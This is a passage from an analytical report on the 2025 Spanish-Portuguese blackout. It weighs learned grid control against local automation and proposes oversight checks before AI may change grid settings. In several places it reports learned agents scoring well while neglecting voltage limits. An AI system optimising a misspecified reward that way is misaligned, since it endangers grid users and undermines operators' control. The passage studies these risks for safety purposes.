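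Each scenario has 8,064 steps. An agent that did nothing survived for 10.5% of them on average. One trained with PPO to shift generation survived for 20.7%, and one trained to change the topology survived for 40.3%. A heavily refined PPO agent reached 91.8%. The AlphaZero-style agent reached 92.8% with its original reward and 98.4% with a simpler one, which gives one point for each step the grid survives. The last three figures are averages of the best performance reached in each of four training runs, so typical performance was somewhat lower.

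The agent learned fastest and most steadily when its only inputs were line loads. Adding voltages and all other measurements slowed learning and did not improve the peak result. Zetto and colleagues recommend the smaller set of inputs, which is sensible for relieving overloads. But the result also shows that an agent can score well on the benchmark while ignoring voltage, even though high voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal when their lines were lightly loaded.

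The search seems to contribute more to performance than the learning. A version without guidance from the neural network survived for 7,220 steps at its peak, compared with 7,250 for the version with guidance, and needed less training. Several entries without reinforcement learning also finished in the top three in the competitions. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) also works without a learned decision rule, ranking candidate actions by their predicted effect on congestion and cost.

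*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says that learning-based methods still fail in a significant fraction of scenarios, but it bases this on a 2022 source. The newer result is much better, at least on the small grid. Larger tests are under way in AI4REALNET, a European project that includes RTE and TenneT. In February 2026, the project planned to combine its software on a virtual machine at RTE that April, which suggests a test environment rather than live control (AI4REALNET, 2026).

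### Learned voltage control, from Jiangsu to recent simulations

The clearest published case of learned voltage control in a transmission control room is Grid Mind, which researchers working with the grid company of Jiangsu province, China, presented in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent chose voltage targets for generators on a 14-bus test grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the agent had learned two sets of targets that worked in every scenario. Two fixed settings would have done as well, so the test showed little about how the agent would cope with a changing grid.

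The group then moved to real data. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report deploying a prototype in Jiangsu's control centre to regulate voltage and reduce losses. The deployment alone does not show that the agent's commands reached the power stations without an operator's approval.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, used 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from January to March 2020, each with a voltage or line flow outside its limits. The task was to remove every violation by setting voltage targets for the power plants. A reinforcement learning agent failed to solve 22 of 1,000 test snapshots, and a simpler network trained to imitate successful actions failed to solve 21. Both solved the rest in one step.

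When the researchers drew the targets at random and kept trying, they solved all but 13 test cases, in about 12 attempts on average. An operator could make those attempts in a simulator and send only the successful one to the plants. The learned models therefore saved some computing time but solved slightly fewer cases than random choice. The researchers also split snapshots from the same three months at random into training and test sets, so many test cases may have closely resembled training cases. The result does not show how the models would perform in a season or an emergency absent from the training data.

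Recent simulations of local distribution grids show that an AI agent can neglect voltage when it is also rewarded for something else. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares how well four learned methods reduce losses while keeping voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit. The agent trained with the common soft actor-critic method broke the voltage limits most often, yet in every paired test it had lower losses than one of the agents that broke them less often. Other methods brought violations close to zero, so learned control does not inherently have this problem. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), agents training without human help also tried actions that reduced losses but sometimes broke the limits. Human corrections steered the agent away from these actions, though losses were slightly higher as a result.

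### Screening for dangerous trips without learning

Albustami and Taha's software checks a list of possible events, such as the loss of a plant or a sudden cut in its output. It does not train a model or choose a policy. For each event, it uses the K test to find how much of each relay's margin would be used up over the next second or two. It flags the event if it predicts that another plant would trip, and certifies it as safe only if a cautious upper estimate of the voltage stays below every relay's threshold.

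The researchers checked the method's results against full simulations. On four standard test grids, 55 of 185 events caused another plant to trip within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with 5 of the 130 safe events, a false alarm rate of about 4%. It certified 122 events as safe and left three undecided. In every dangerous event, it correctly identified the next plant to trip and predicted the time of the trip to within 45 milliseconds. It was much less accurate about later trips.

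False alarms were more common on the 2,000-bus grid that the researchers had stressed to imitate Spain's. In simulations with relays that wait one second, 33 of the 74 events were dangerous, 39 were safe, and two could not be scored because their simulations stopped early. The method flagged all 33 dangerous events, but also 11 of the safe ones (28%). Because it flagged more than half of the events, an operator would learn less about which one to prevent than about the grid as a whole, which was one trip away from a cascade.

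Screening the whole list took 220 seconds on one processor core, while simulating every event in full took 11,148 seconds. The screening is fast enough to run every few minutes, and more cores could shorten it. A trained neural network would be faster but would not provide a calculated upper limit on the voltage.

The method can also search for fast changes in reactive power that would prevent every trip within the time window. On the test grids, it found such a remedy for 34 of the 60 events that threatened to push a relay past its threshold. In six of those 34, plants tripped after the window ended because the voltage kept rising and the remedy was too small. In most of the events without a remedy, the voltage jumped past the threshold at once, but the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to start responding, so no controller, learned or otherwise, could have prevented those trips by reacting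 to the event.

The number of events the software can certify depends on the voltage data available for the relays. With live measurements at the relays, accurate to 0.002 per unit, it certified 110 of the 185 events. When it calculated the relay voltage from the transformer's tap position and the plant's measured power, the number fell to 61. With only transmission measurements, 98% of plants had insufficient data and the software certified no events. On the three larger test grids, an uncertainty of 0.01 per unit in the relay thresholds removed almost every certificate.

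### What the experiments leave out

| Study | Grid | Overvoltage relays | Missing data | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 9 buses | Not modelled | None | Generator regulators |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations | Not modelled | None, though some versions saw fewer measurements | No other agents |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jiangsu's grid, as snapshots | Not modelled | None | Not modelled over time |
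| Albustami and Taha | Up to 2,000 buses | Modelled | Tested | Regulators and inverters, but no tap changers or direct-current links |

Good results on a small grid may not carry over to a large one. The 14-substation grid has 203 distinct switching actions, few enough for the search to explore well, but even so the agent needed about 40 million training steps. Each added substation multiplies the number of possible topologies. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their nine-bus study as a proof of concept and leave larger grids to future work.

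The learned agents also trained in simulators where plants do not disconnect on overvoltage, so they could not learn that a rise of a few kilovolts can disconnect hundreds of megawatts of generation. Adding relays to the simulators would help only if the relays' thresholds and delays were right, and Spain's grid operator did not have reliable values for many plants.

Only Albustami and Taha tested what happens when data are missing, and their software withheld certification. An ordinary trained policy, unless its designers add a similar safeguard, produces an action from whatever numbers it receives, including an outdated tap position. Albustami and Taha's method uses the same models as the simulations that validate it, so an error in those models would go unnoticed. Nobody has yet compared the method's predictions with measurements from a real grid.

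None of these experiments had several independent decision-makers correcting the same voltage. On a real grid, plant owners, distribution companies and neighbouring operators all change settings, often without knowing what the others are about to do. Two controllers that each pass a test alone can make the voltage swing back and forth when they act together. If the voltage is 6 kV too high and each controller orders enough absorption to lower it by 6 kV, the voltage ends up 6 kV too low, both controllers reverse their orders, and the cycle starts again.

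## What an AI decision layer could have done at each stage of the blackout

No investigation examined what an AI system would have done on 28 April 2025, so any answer has to be inferred from the recorded times, voltages and equipment. The answer differs by stage because the time for a decision shrank from minutes to milliseconds while fewer and fewer devices could respond.

| Stage | Time available | Devices that could act in time | Important missing data |
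|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillations, 12:03 to 12:22 | 19 minutes | Lines, exports, reactors, generator settings | Source of the 0.63 Hz oscillation |
| Rising voltage, 12:22 to 12:32 | 10 minutes | Reactors, transformer taps, postponed export cuts | Relay voltages, tap positions |
| Final rise, 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 57 seconds | Generator regulators, reactors with automatic switching | Relay voltages, rooftop solar output |
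| After the Granada trip | 19 seconds | Generator regulators, emergency schemes prepared beforehand | Overvoltage margins near Badajoz |
| From the first Badajoz trip to separation | 5 seconds | Local regulators, inverters in voltage control mode | Anything that only the control room measures |

### 12:03 to 12:22: more damping, higher voltage

During the oscillations, the operators had minutes to act and many devices to choose from. Red Eléctrica describes damping as the "top priority" in such a situation, and the operators damped the oscillations with measures that raised the voltage.

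An agent trained on damping and line loading could make the same trade. Papadopoulos and colleagues reward their agent with 20 points times the damping ratio, penalise overloaded lines and leave high voltage out. In the second oscillation, damping rose from near zero to about 4%. Without overloads, and before the cost of shifting generation, the score per step would have risen from 1.0 to

1 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.8

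while the voltage climbed. Connecting a line costs nothing under this reward, and a lightly loaded line never incurs a penalty.

The agent can also increase damping by raising generators' voltage targets. A change of 0.01 per unit, or 4 kV on a 400 kV grid, costs 0.2 points once, but the extra damping earns points at every remaining step. Over a full 20-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, one point per step adds up to

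(1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 18.2

so the change pays for itself if it raises the damping ratio by more than 0.2 / (20 × 18.2) = 0.00055, or about 0.06 percentage points. In the tests, only the agents rewarded for damping made use of voltage targets. The cap on those targets, 1.05 per unit, corresponds to 420 kV in Spain. The Granada transformer tripped with 417.9 kV on its transmission side.

Adding overvoltage margin to the reward can change which action scores higher. Suppose action A raises damping by 4 percentage points but shrinks the smallest overvoltage margin from 0.020 to 0.005 per unit, while action B raises damping by 2.5 points and leaves the margin unchanged. Under the original reward, A scores 0.8 points and B scores 0.5. If the new reward subtracts 50 times any shortfall in margin below 0.020 per unit, A's score drops by 50 × 0.015 = 0.75 points to 0.05, while B's stays at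 0.5.

But that penalty would not have been enough at 12:05. The voltage at Almaraz had just dipped below 375 kV, so overvoltage margins looked ample, and a score based on the current voltage would have favoured disconnecting reactors, as the operators did. The agent would have needed to anticipate that the voltage would rebound once the swings stopped. Whether it could would depend partly on the length of its training episodes. If each step stood for one minute, a 20-step episode that began at 12:05 would end at 12:25, before the final rise.

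Checking each measure separately can also miss their combined effect. Albustami and Taha found that no single export cut used more than 7% of any plant's overvoltage margin on four standard test grids. But in the first version of their 2,000-node model, they energised two lines, cut exports by 1,000 MW and reduced renewable output by 208 MW. Within a minute, the voltage at the most exposed relay rose from 1.09 to 1.0999996 per unit, just below the relay's threshold of 1.10.

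At this stage, software might have helped most by finding the source of the first oscillation. Red Eléctrica discovered afterwards that small disturbances at 0.6 Hz had been occurring since 10:30, an hour and a half before the strong one. It also found that during the later disturbance, the suspected solar plant's reactive power varied while its active power stayed steady. A program that scanned high-speed recordings for recurring frequencies might have detected the pattern without needing any authority over the grid. If operators had then found the plant and asked its owner to disconnect it, they might have avoided some of the measures that raised the voltage. EPRI also concludes that those measures treated the symptoms without removing the underlying cause.

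This is easier to see in hindsight. Red Eléctrica searched for a 0.6 Hz oscillation because it already knew that frequency mattered, and Spain had few of the instruments needed to trace an oscillation to one plant. Removing the plant also would not have corrected the weak damping between Spain and the rest of Europe.

### 12:22 to 12:32: ten minutes for advice

The case for AI advice is strongest in these ten minutes. The oscillations had stopped, operators still had time to approve an action, and a large share of the reactors was available. Operators also knew that exports to Portugal would start falling at 12:27.

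The gas plants operators were considering would have started too late, so good advice would have concerned equipment that was already connected or that they could connect within minutes.

Connecting reactors carried a risk, because another oscillation might pull the voltage too low. The first oscillation, which gives a rough idea of the margin, began with the grid near 400 kV and pulled the worst-affected places down to about 375 kV, a drop of 25 kV. At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV. If operators had lowered it by 10 kV, the same drop would have taken it to between 375 and 385 kV, at or just above the lower limit.

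Two 150 MVAr reactors near Granada would have been enough to lower the voltage there by 10 kV, judging by how much it rose when the transformer tripped. In the final minute, the voltage at Granada rose by about 0.29 kV per second, so starting 10 kV lower would have delayed the transformer's trip by about 35 seconds, or prevented it if the rise had ended first. The jump at Granada probably overstates how strongly a reactor affects the voltage, so the actual reduction and delay would probably have been smaller.

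Advice could also have been to postpone the 545 MW cut in exports to Portugal, since the swings had died out. If solar plants at a power factor of 0.98 had supplied the whole reduction, postponing it would have preserved

545 × 0.203 = 111 MVAr

of absorption, more than all the conventional plants in the south were providing. The operators had ordered the cut to improve damping, so the software would again have needed a way to weigh damping against voltage.

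An accurate forecast was probably impossible, since even the expert panel's static models do not reproduce most of the final voltage rise. Albustami and Taha think the exact course of the event would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. An AI decision layer could therefore have warned operators which plants would trip if the voltage rose by another 10 kV, without forecasting the rise itself.

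Their screening software does something similar. When applied to the stressed model before the voltage rise, it flagged a sudden 708 MW cut in renewable output as dangerous, and it was fast enough to finish two runs between 12:22 and 12:32. But it had the relay settings and voltages of every plant in the model, and Red Eléctrica lacked this data for many Spanish plants.

A simpler warning could have used the transmission voltage alone. Rouco and colleagues calculate the root mean square of its rate of change:

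R = √(average of (dV/dt)² over a moving time window)

The comparison covers three unstable days and one normal day, too few to show how often an alarm based on R would go off without cause.

R might also have fallen just before the blackout, so it is more useful as a sign of trouble earlier in the day than as an alarm for the last minute. For a regular swing with frequency f and amplitude A, R equals 2πfA / √2. The second oscillation moved the voltage at Almaraz by up to 28 kV from peak to trough, so A was 14 kV and R about 12 kV per second. A steady rise of 15 kV in 57 seconds gives only 0.26 kV per second. With a window of about a minute and fast enough measurements, R would have dropped by a factor of almost 50 between the oscillation and the rise that caused the blackout.

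Any tool would also have had to keep up with the operators. EPRI notes that decision-support tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them, and that rapid switching can outpace them. The Spanish government's list shows seven reactor operations between 12:24 and 12:28. If a tool had run at 12:23 and again at 12:28, the switching would have made its first advice out of date, and its second would have arrived after most of the switching was done.

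### 12:32:00 to 12:32:57: too fast for approval

Suppose software needs 10 seconds of data to recognise the final rise, an operator takes 20 seconds to read and approve its advice, and the switching takes another 30 seconds. The reactor would connect at 12:33:00, three seconds after the Granada trip. If the software could connect the reactor itself within 5 seconds, it would do so at 12:32:15, 42 seconds before the trip. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert called the time that manual operation takes "incompatible" with what the event required.

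In this example, the benefit would have come from the authority to act rather than from learning. An automatic reactor with a fixed voltage threshold would also have connected before the trip, and a fixed rule based on how fast the voltage was rising could have acted as early as the learned model.

An AI system in the control room would also have had few fast devices to command. Gouverneur lists lines, reactors, capacitors and transformer taps as manual measures, and renewable plants could not yet receive voltage-control setpoints.

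That missing channel may have mattered more than any algorithm. Albustami and Taha looked for the smallest remedy for two simulated cascades, using one type of device at a time. Only the renewable plants could prevent the trips alone, by absorbing an extra 73 MVAr of reactive power in one case and 67 MVAr in the other. STATCOMs totalling 400 and 500 MVAr could not, because a device's effectiveness depends on how strongly and quickly it affects the threatened relay. Manually switched reactors contributed nothing within the one-second window.

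The remedy also depends on how far ahead the software looks. The 67 MVAr of reactive power prevented all 17 trips within the one-second window, but the voltage kept rising and 12 plants tripped later. With a two-second window, this case and five similar ones needed 1.3 to 2 times as much, and no plant tripped before the simulations ended.

### The 19 seconds after Granada

The Granada trip removed 165 MVAr of absorption. A reactor rated at 150 MVAr at 400 kV absorbs

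150 × (424 / 400)² = 169 MVAr

at the voltage measured after the trip, so one nearby reactor could have replaced the loss. A person could not have chosen and connected it in 19 seconds, but an automatic scheme could have.

Albustami and Taha describe how software could prepare such schemes. Each time the grid's state is updated, the software calculates a response to every event it cannot certify as safe. The response starts as soon as a particular breaker opens, with the voltage at the threatened relay as a backup trigger. It might connect a reactor, put solar plants in voltage control mode or order a converter station to absorb more reactive power. If no fast response would be enough, operators have to act before the event, for example by reconnecting a reactor or postponing a line switching. An AI system could help choose the responses minutes ahead, and a fixed rule would carry them out.

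Nobody has established why the plants near Badajoz tripped, so it is uncertain whether replacing the absorption lost at Granada would have kept them connected. Even a small reduction in voltage might have been enough if the voltage was slightly too high, but it would have made no difference if a relay was faulty or acted for another reason.

### The last five seconds

Control-room readings arrive too slowly for an AI system to rely on them at this stage. The next set could have arrived after the whole third group of plants had disconnected.

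Even a much faster system would have been too late to prevent some trips. In one of Albustami and Taha's test cases, a load disconnection instantly used up 86% of a plant's overvoltage margin and pushed its relay past the threshold within 5 milliseconds, before any device could respond. Only controls already working at the plants, with spare capacity, could have limited the voltage at this stage.

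Giving an AI agent the wrong objective would have been especially dangerous here. Frequency was falling, so an agent rewarded only for keeping frequency stable would have disconnected consumers, as the existing defence plans did. In four variants of Albustami and Taha's first model, 18 of the 32 load disconnections they screened raised the voltage at a plant's relay to its threshold.

### The case for learned control

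Some engineers argue that grids need learned control because people can no longer make these decisions quickly enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues make a moderate version of this argument, saying that operators must consider more controllable equipment and more uncertainty in less time, and that line loading and stability now affect each other too much to be studied separately. Conventional optimisation could in principle handle both at once, but including the grid's dynamics usually makes it too slow for real-time use. A learned agent does most of the computing during training and then chooses an action almost immediately.

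The events of 28 April support part of this. Power Magazine concludes that the failures unfolded faster than operators could respond. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the operators solved one problem while creating another. A tool that showed both consequences before each switching action could have helped, if its designers had included both in its objective.

Calculation speed was not the main obstacle, though. In the ten minutes before the final rise, existing methods had time to run. In the final minute, the grid lacked fast devices that a control room could command, and a faster decision is of little use if a reactor must be switched by hand or a solar plant cannot accept an order. In the last seconds, no central system could have received data in time.

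### The case for simple local automation

A competing view is that fixed rules at the plants and substations would have been enough. The expert panel lends this view some support by recommending voltage control mode at renewable plants and automatic reactors, although it did not claim that these two measures alone would have prevented the blackout. EPRI also considers automatic switching of reactors and similar equipment effective, and notes that Spain hardly used it.

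Simulations strongly support this position. In Albustami and Taha's model of the blackout, no plant tripped when the renewable plants controlled voltage, which they can do without a forecast. On three other test grids, the same change reduced the worst cascades from 11 trips to 2, from 4 to none and from 17 to 1.

Red Eléctrica's objection that reactors cannot replace dynamic control by generators applies only to reactors. Red Eléctrica's own *The SO presents its report* (2025) recommends a dynamic voltage control service that covers all generation, which strengthens the case for voltage control at the plants.

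A controller at a solar plant cannot decide how many gas plants should run tomorrow, whether damping an oscillation justifies a higher voltage across the country, or how to set all the local devices so that they work together. Software that analyzes the whole grid could help with these slower decisions, where an operator has time to check its advice.

### The case that AI adds coupling

The third position is that another layer of software could make the grid more tightly coupled. The reasoning follows from Perrow's work on accidents, although he did not write about grid control by machine learning. If many controllers use the same model, data and timing, an error in one is likely to occur in all of them.

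Suppose each of 20 plants has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful action at a given moment. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more make the error together is about one in 730,000. If all 20 use one model that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all 20 make the error together is 1 in 100. In both cases, an average of 0.2 plants make the error, and testing each plant separately would give the same 1% error rate.

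The action does not have to be an error from the plant owner's point of view. Suppose 20 solar plants in one area each produce 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98, and an advisory service tells all of them to cut output to 60 MW because the price has turned negative. Together they drop 800 MW and stop absorbing

800 × 0.203 = 162 MVAr

which is almost exactly what the Granada trip removed. If the plants followed the advice one per minute, the grid would lose about 8 MVAr at a time.

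In voltage control mode, the reactive power a plant absorbs depends on the voltage instead of the plant's output. Assume that the cut would by itself raise the voltage by 2 kV, because the lines would carry less power, and that each 100 MVAr of lost absorption would add 3.6 kV, the rise measured at Granada. Assume also that each plant in this mode absorbs 3 MVAr more for every kilovolt of increase, or 60 MVAr per kilovolt for all 20 plants.

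| Mode | Change in absorption | Voltage rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power factor | −162 MVAr | 2 + 162 × 0.036 = 7.8 kV |
| Voltage control | +38 MVAr | 2 / (1 + 60 × 0.036) = 0.6 kV |

Treating all the plants as connected at one point exaggerates the rise at fixed power factor, but the modes would still differ. Cutting output also frees capacity for an inverter to absorb more reactive power. If its other limits allow, an inverter rated at 105 MVA can absorb up to √(105² − 100²) = 32 MVAr while producing 100 MW, and up to √(105² − 60²) = 86 MVAr while producing 60 MW.

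Voltage control mode gives less protection against a shared error in the voltage target. If one model set all 20 targets 4 kV too high, the same calculation shows that the voltage would rise by 2.7 kV and the plants would absorb 76 MVAr less. The plants would all be following their instructions correctly, and their own feedback would limit the rise but not eliminate it.

Simultaneous action is a problem even in grids without learned controllers. On 28 April, for example, the balancing orders went mostly to solar plants in the south. Enlit World cites a rapid drop in solar output after negative prices as an example of the changes the European panel wants to limit. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists complex interactions between participants among the main lessons and calls for better coordination between generators and grid companies.

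The speed of the output cut also mattered in simulation. Albustami and Taha applied the 708 MW cut to their model's 26 renewable plants within half a second instead of 48 seconds. The first plant tripped 1.23 seconds after the cut began, compared with 15.2 seconds in the main run, and 17 plants tripped within two seconds. The comparison is inexact because the faster run left out some controls and used relays that reset more easily. Neither run included a learned controller.

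There is therefore good evidence that many plants acting together can destabilise the voltage. The claim that learned controllers would cause this on a real grid is a conjecture from that evidence. The conjecture assumes that plant owners would buy similar models, feed them the same prices or forecasts, and face no limit on how fast they could change output. The experiments with grid agents cannot settle the question because each had only one decision-maker.

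The main reply to the coupling argument is that grids already run on shared prices, schedules and rules, and that software could reduce the danger by spreading actions out. A central system with all 20 planned cuts on record could schedule them one after another, while separate owners would have to exchange their plans to do the same. But the central system would be a shared point of failure. A ramp limit at each plant would slow a simultaneous cut even if the central system had triggered it by mistake.

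## What to require before an AI system may change grid settings

Before judging an AI system, an assessor should ask whether the grid company needs AI for the task, since simple automation could have done much of what was missing on 28 April. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) likewise advises owners of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, to consider established technology before AI. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies.

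If the company still has a good reason to use AI, the blackout suggests eight checks. No regulator prescribes them as a set.

| Check | Failure it guards against | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix authority by time scale | Orders or advice that arrive too late to help | Measured delays exceed the time available |
| 2. Keep relays and fast local control independent | One fault disables both the AI system and the protection | Local devices stop responding when engineers unplug the AI system |
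| 3. Bound actions with a separate check on relay margins | An action that looks safe on the transmission grid trips a plant | A forbidden test command reaches the equipment |
| 4. Define what happens when the system is silent, wrong or off | Plants keep following an outdated order | Settings stay unchanged after the link fails |
| 5. Replay past incidents with bad data | Confident orders based on missing or false readings | Orders stay the same when testers remove the readings behind them |
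| 6. Run the system without authority first | Problems that appear only in live operation | Proposals conflict with operators' actions or arrive after them |
| 7. Record inputs and decisions with accurate clocks | Nobody can establish what caused what | Engineers cannot reconstruct a test event from the logs |
| 8. Name who answers for its actions | Each party blames another | The parties give different answers about the same scenario |

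### Limits on authority

The first check compares the time a decision has with the time it takes:

total delay = age of the data + computing + approval + switching

An AI system should have authority over a decision only if this total is well below the time the grid could take to reach a dangerous state. Albustami and Taha apply a similar rule to shunt reactors, counting a reactor as a means of control only over periods longer than it takes to switch.

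For a grid like Spain's, the limits could look like this:

| Time until the action must take effect | Authority of the AI system |
|---|---|
| Hours | Proposes which plants run and in which mode |
| 5 to 60 minutes | Proposes changes to reactors, lines and exports, which an operator approves |
| A few seconds to 5 minutes | Prepares responses in advance, which automatic devices carry out by fixed rules |
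| Less than that | None |

The five-minute boundary is a judgement. On 28 April, the voltage began to rise at 12:22, and the first reactor connection on the government's list came about four minutes later.

The second check is that relays and the fast voltage controls at power plants must work with the AI system disconnected. Engineers can test this at one plant by unplugging the system and applying a sudden voltage change to the relay and the inverter. They should also check whether the AI system and the local control share instruments, because one faulty voltage sensor could give both a wrong reading. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and advises owners to settle in the contract when they can switch the AI off. An independent relay can still have the wrong threshold, so engineers should correct relay settings before they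 give any AI system authority. The AI system may flag a suspicious relay setting but should have no means of changing it.

For the third check, a separate program tests each order before it reaches the equipment. It allows the order only if, at every relay,

V + ΔV + ε ≤ V_trip − m

where V is the present voltage at the relay, ΔV is the highest rise that the action could cause there, ε is the uncertainty in the data, V_trip is the relay's threshold and m is a reserve. Take a relay at 1.082 per unit with a threshold of 1.10 and a reserve of 0.005. An action that raises the voltage by 0.006, with an uncertainty of 0.005, gives 1.093. That is below 1.095, so the program allows it. If nobody knows the transformer's tap position and the uncertainty is 0.020, the result is 1.108 and the program refuses.

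The program should repeat the test as if the grid had lost any one plant or shared transformer, such as the one at Granada. It must also track the margin it has already granted. If two systems each request 0.006 of an available 0.010, it must reject one of the requests. Actions that lower the voltage need a separate rule, which should allow them if the voltage stays above its lower limit. Without that rule, missing data would block the connection of a reactor just when the grid needs it.

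The AI system must not be able to alter this program, its data or its thresholds, so the program should run on a separate computer that the AI system's account cannot change. Testers can send the program orders it should refuse and check whether it accepts any. These measures do not protect against an error in the relay database, which engineers can find only by comparing its entries with the devices on site.

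If the AI system stops sending orders, the plants may keep following the last one, which may no longer suit conditions on the grid. The transformer at Granada probably had a similar problem, with a tap position that suited earlier conditions. Every order should therefore expire after a few minutes, and the plant should then return to a default setting.

The return to the default settings has to be gradual. Suppose an AI system has set the voltage targets of 20 solar plants 4 kV below the default, and the link fails. Under the assumptions of the earlier example of 20 plants with a shared error, if they all returned to the default at once, the voltage would rise by 2.7 kV within seconds. A ramp over ten minutes would limit the rise to about 0.3 kV per minute.

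If the system gives wrong orders rather than none, the grid company needs a measurable limit at which control returns to conventional methods, as CISA also recommends. The limit could be three refused orders within an hour. Operators also have to manage when someone switches the system off. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need in an outage. Regular shifts without the system would keep those skills in use and show whether operators still have them.

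### Testing with past incidents and live data

Besides the recording of 28 April, the fifth check needs recordings of the voltage surge of 22 April 2025, which did not end in a collapse, and of many ordinary days, on which a good system should do nothing. The developer must not have trained the system on the test incidents.

Testers should first replay each incident with complete data. They can then remove the relay voltages, delay some readings, enter a wrong tap position and set a few relay thresholds too high in the database. The AI system passes if it proposes less, or asks a person to decide, as the data get worse. Albustami and Taha's screening software behaved this way when it had poorer relay data.

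A recording contains only the voltages that followed from what the operators did, so testers need a simulator to see what a different action would have done. A test that relies on static models like the European panel's, which missed most of the voltage rise at Granada, would be much too easy. Testers could instead adjust the simulated disturbance until the voltage rises as fast as it did in the recording before letting the AI system act.

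CISA advises testing first in simple simulations, then on realistic equipment outside the live grid, and only then on the live grid. In the sixth check, which belongs at this last stage, the AI system receives live data and records what it would do, but has no connection to the equipment. At first the operators should not see its proposals, since that could change what they do and spoil the comparison. Later they can see the proposals and say which they would have accepted.

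This trial should last at least a year, because a few winter months would miss the mild, sunny spring days when Spain had trouble. The company should repeat at least part of it after each retraining, since a retrained model may behave differently.

### How many tests are enough

Albustami and Taha's software flagged all 55 dangerous events on four standard test grids. That is a good result, but it allows for a higher miss rate than it may seem to. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

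p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Dangerous cases without a miss | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 88 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 88 cases include the 33 dangerous events on the 2,000-node grid, where the software also missed none. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires exactly 2,995 cases with no misses, or about 4,740 with one miss.

Companies reported four days of unstable voltage in the three months before the blackout, a pace of about 16 a year. If each of those days were a dangerous case, a system that missed 5.3% of such cases would miss one about every 14 months, while a system that missed 0.1% would miss one about every 60 years.

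Running 3,000 simulations is practical. Albustami and Taha simulated the whole event list on the 2,000-node grid in about three hours. Making the cases independent and realistic is much harder. If a developer produces 3,000 cases by slightly varying 30 situations, the test may contain little more information than 30 cases, and the highest miss rate compatible with the results of 30 cases is 9.5%. A simulator that leaves out a kind of failure, such as a relay with the wrong setting, provides no evidence about that failure however many cases it runs.

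Live trials cannot supply enough dangerous days, because at 16 a year, collecting 3,000 would take almost 190 years. A year of running the system without authority to change settings can reveal bad data, slow responses and false alarms, but it cannot show that misses are rare. This is the main reason to limit what the system can do as well as test it. The separate check on relay margins and the independent local controls still work in cases that nobody tested.

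### Records and responsibility

For the seventh check, the log should record when each input was measured and when it arrived, because an order may have been reasonable given data that were ten seconds old. It should also record the model version, the order, the result of the separate check, the operator's response and what the equipment then did. CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and identifying the AI system in the logs so that nobody can confuse it with a person or another machine.

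The clocks that timestamp the logs have to be accurate enough to put events in order. For the closest trips on 28 April, each clock could be off by no more than about 13 milliseconds. An assessor can check this by switching two test devices a known interval apart and asking engineers who did not see the test to work out the order from the logs.

For the eighth check, the grid company, the plant owner and the software supplier should each say in writing who would be responsible if an AI system ordered lower voltage targets for several plants, one plant's data were wrong, an operator approved the order and a plant tripped. If their answers differ, they will probably dispute responsibility after a real incident, as Red Eléctrica and the power companies did after the blackout. One person on every shift also needs the authority to switch the AI system off without asking anyone.

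### Human approval or automatic action

Requiring human approval for an AI system's changes protects the grid only if operators read the system's advice and reject it when it is wrong. They may not read it. Swissgrid found that its operators hardly used its advisory tool.

Albustami and Taha's software raised false alarms on roughly 4% of safe events on the standard test grids. At that rate, a tool that checks a safe grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would give operators 11 or 12 false alarms a day. With 16 dangerous days a year, they would see about 260 false alarms between one dangerous day and the next. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and it advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

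The opposite risk is that operators approve everything the AI proposes. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. The guidance doesn't give a rate for this, so a grid company should measure it among its own staff by mixing wrong proposals into simulator training. If operators reject 18 of 20 wrong proposals, the share they let through could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Until the company has measured how often its operators reject wrong proposals, it should not count their approval as a safeguard.

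Automatic action avoids both problems but removes the chance to correct a mistake. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also lists cascading failure through "tighter coupling of actions" as a possible effect of unreliable AI, which supports the concern that AI could make a grid more tightly coupled.

Whether an operator should approve an AI system's changes depends on the time available and the consequences of a mistake. Operators should approve changes to reactors, lines and plant schedules when they have minutes or hours to check them. An AI system may act without approval where something independent can compensate for its errors, as the automatic reserves do for Swissgrid's tool. For emergencies that leave only seconds, operators can approve a set of responses in advance, and a fixed rule can then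 carry out the right one without waiting for a person.

### The rules in late 2026

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act defines to include AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

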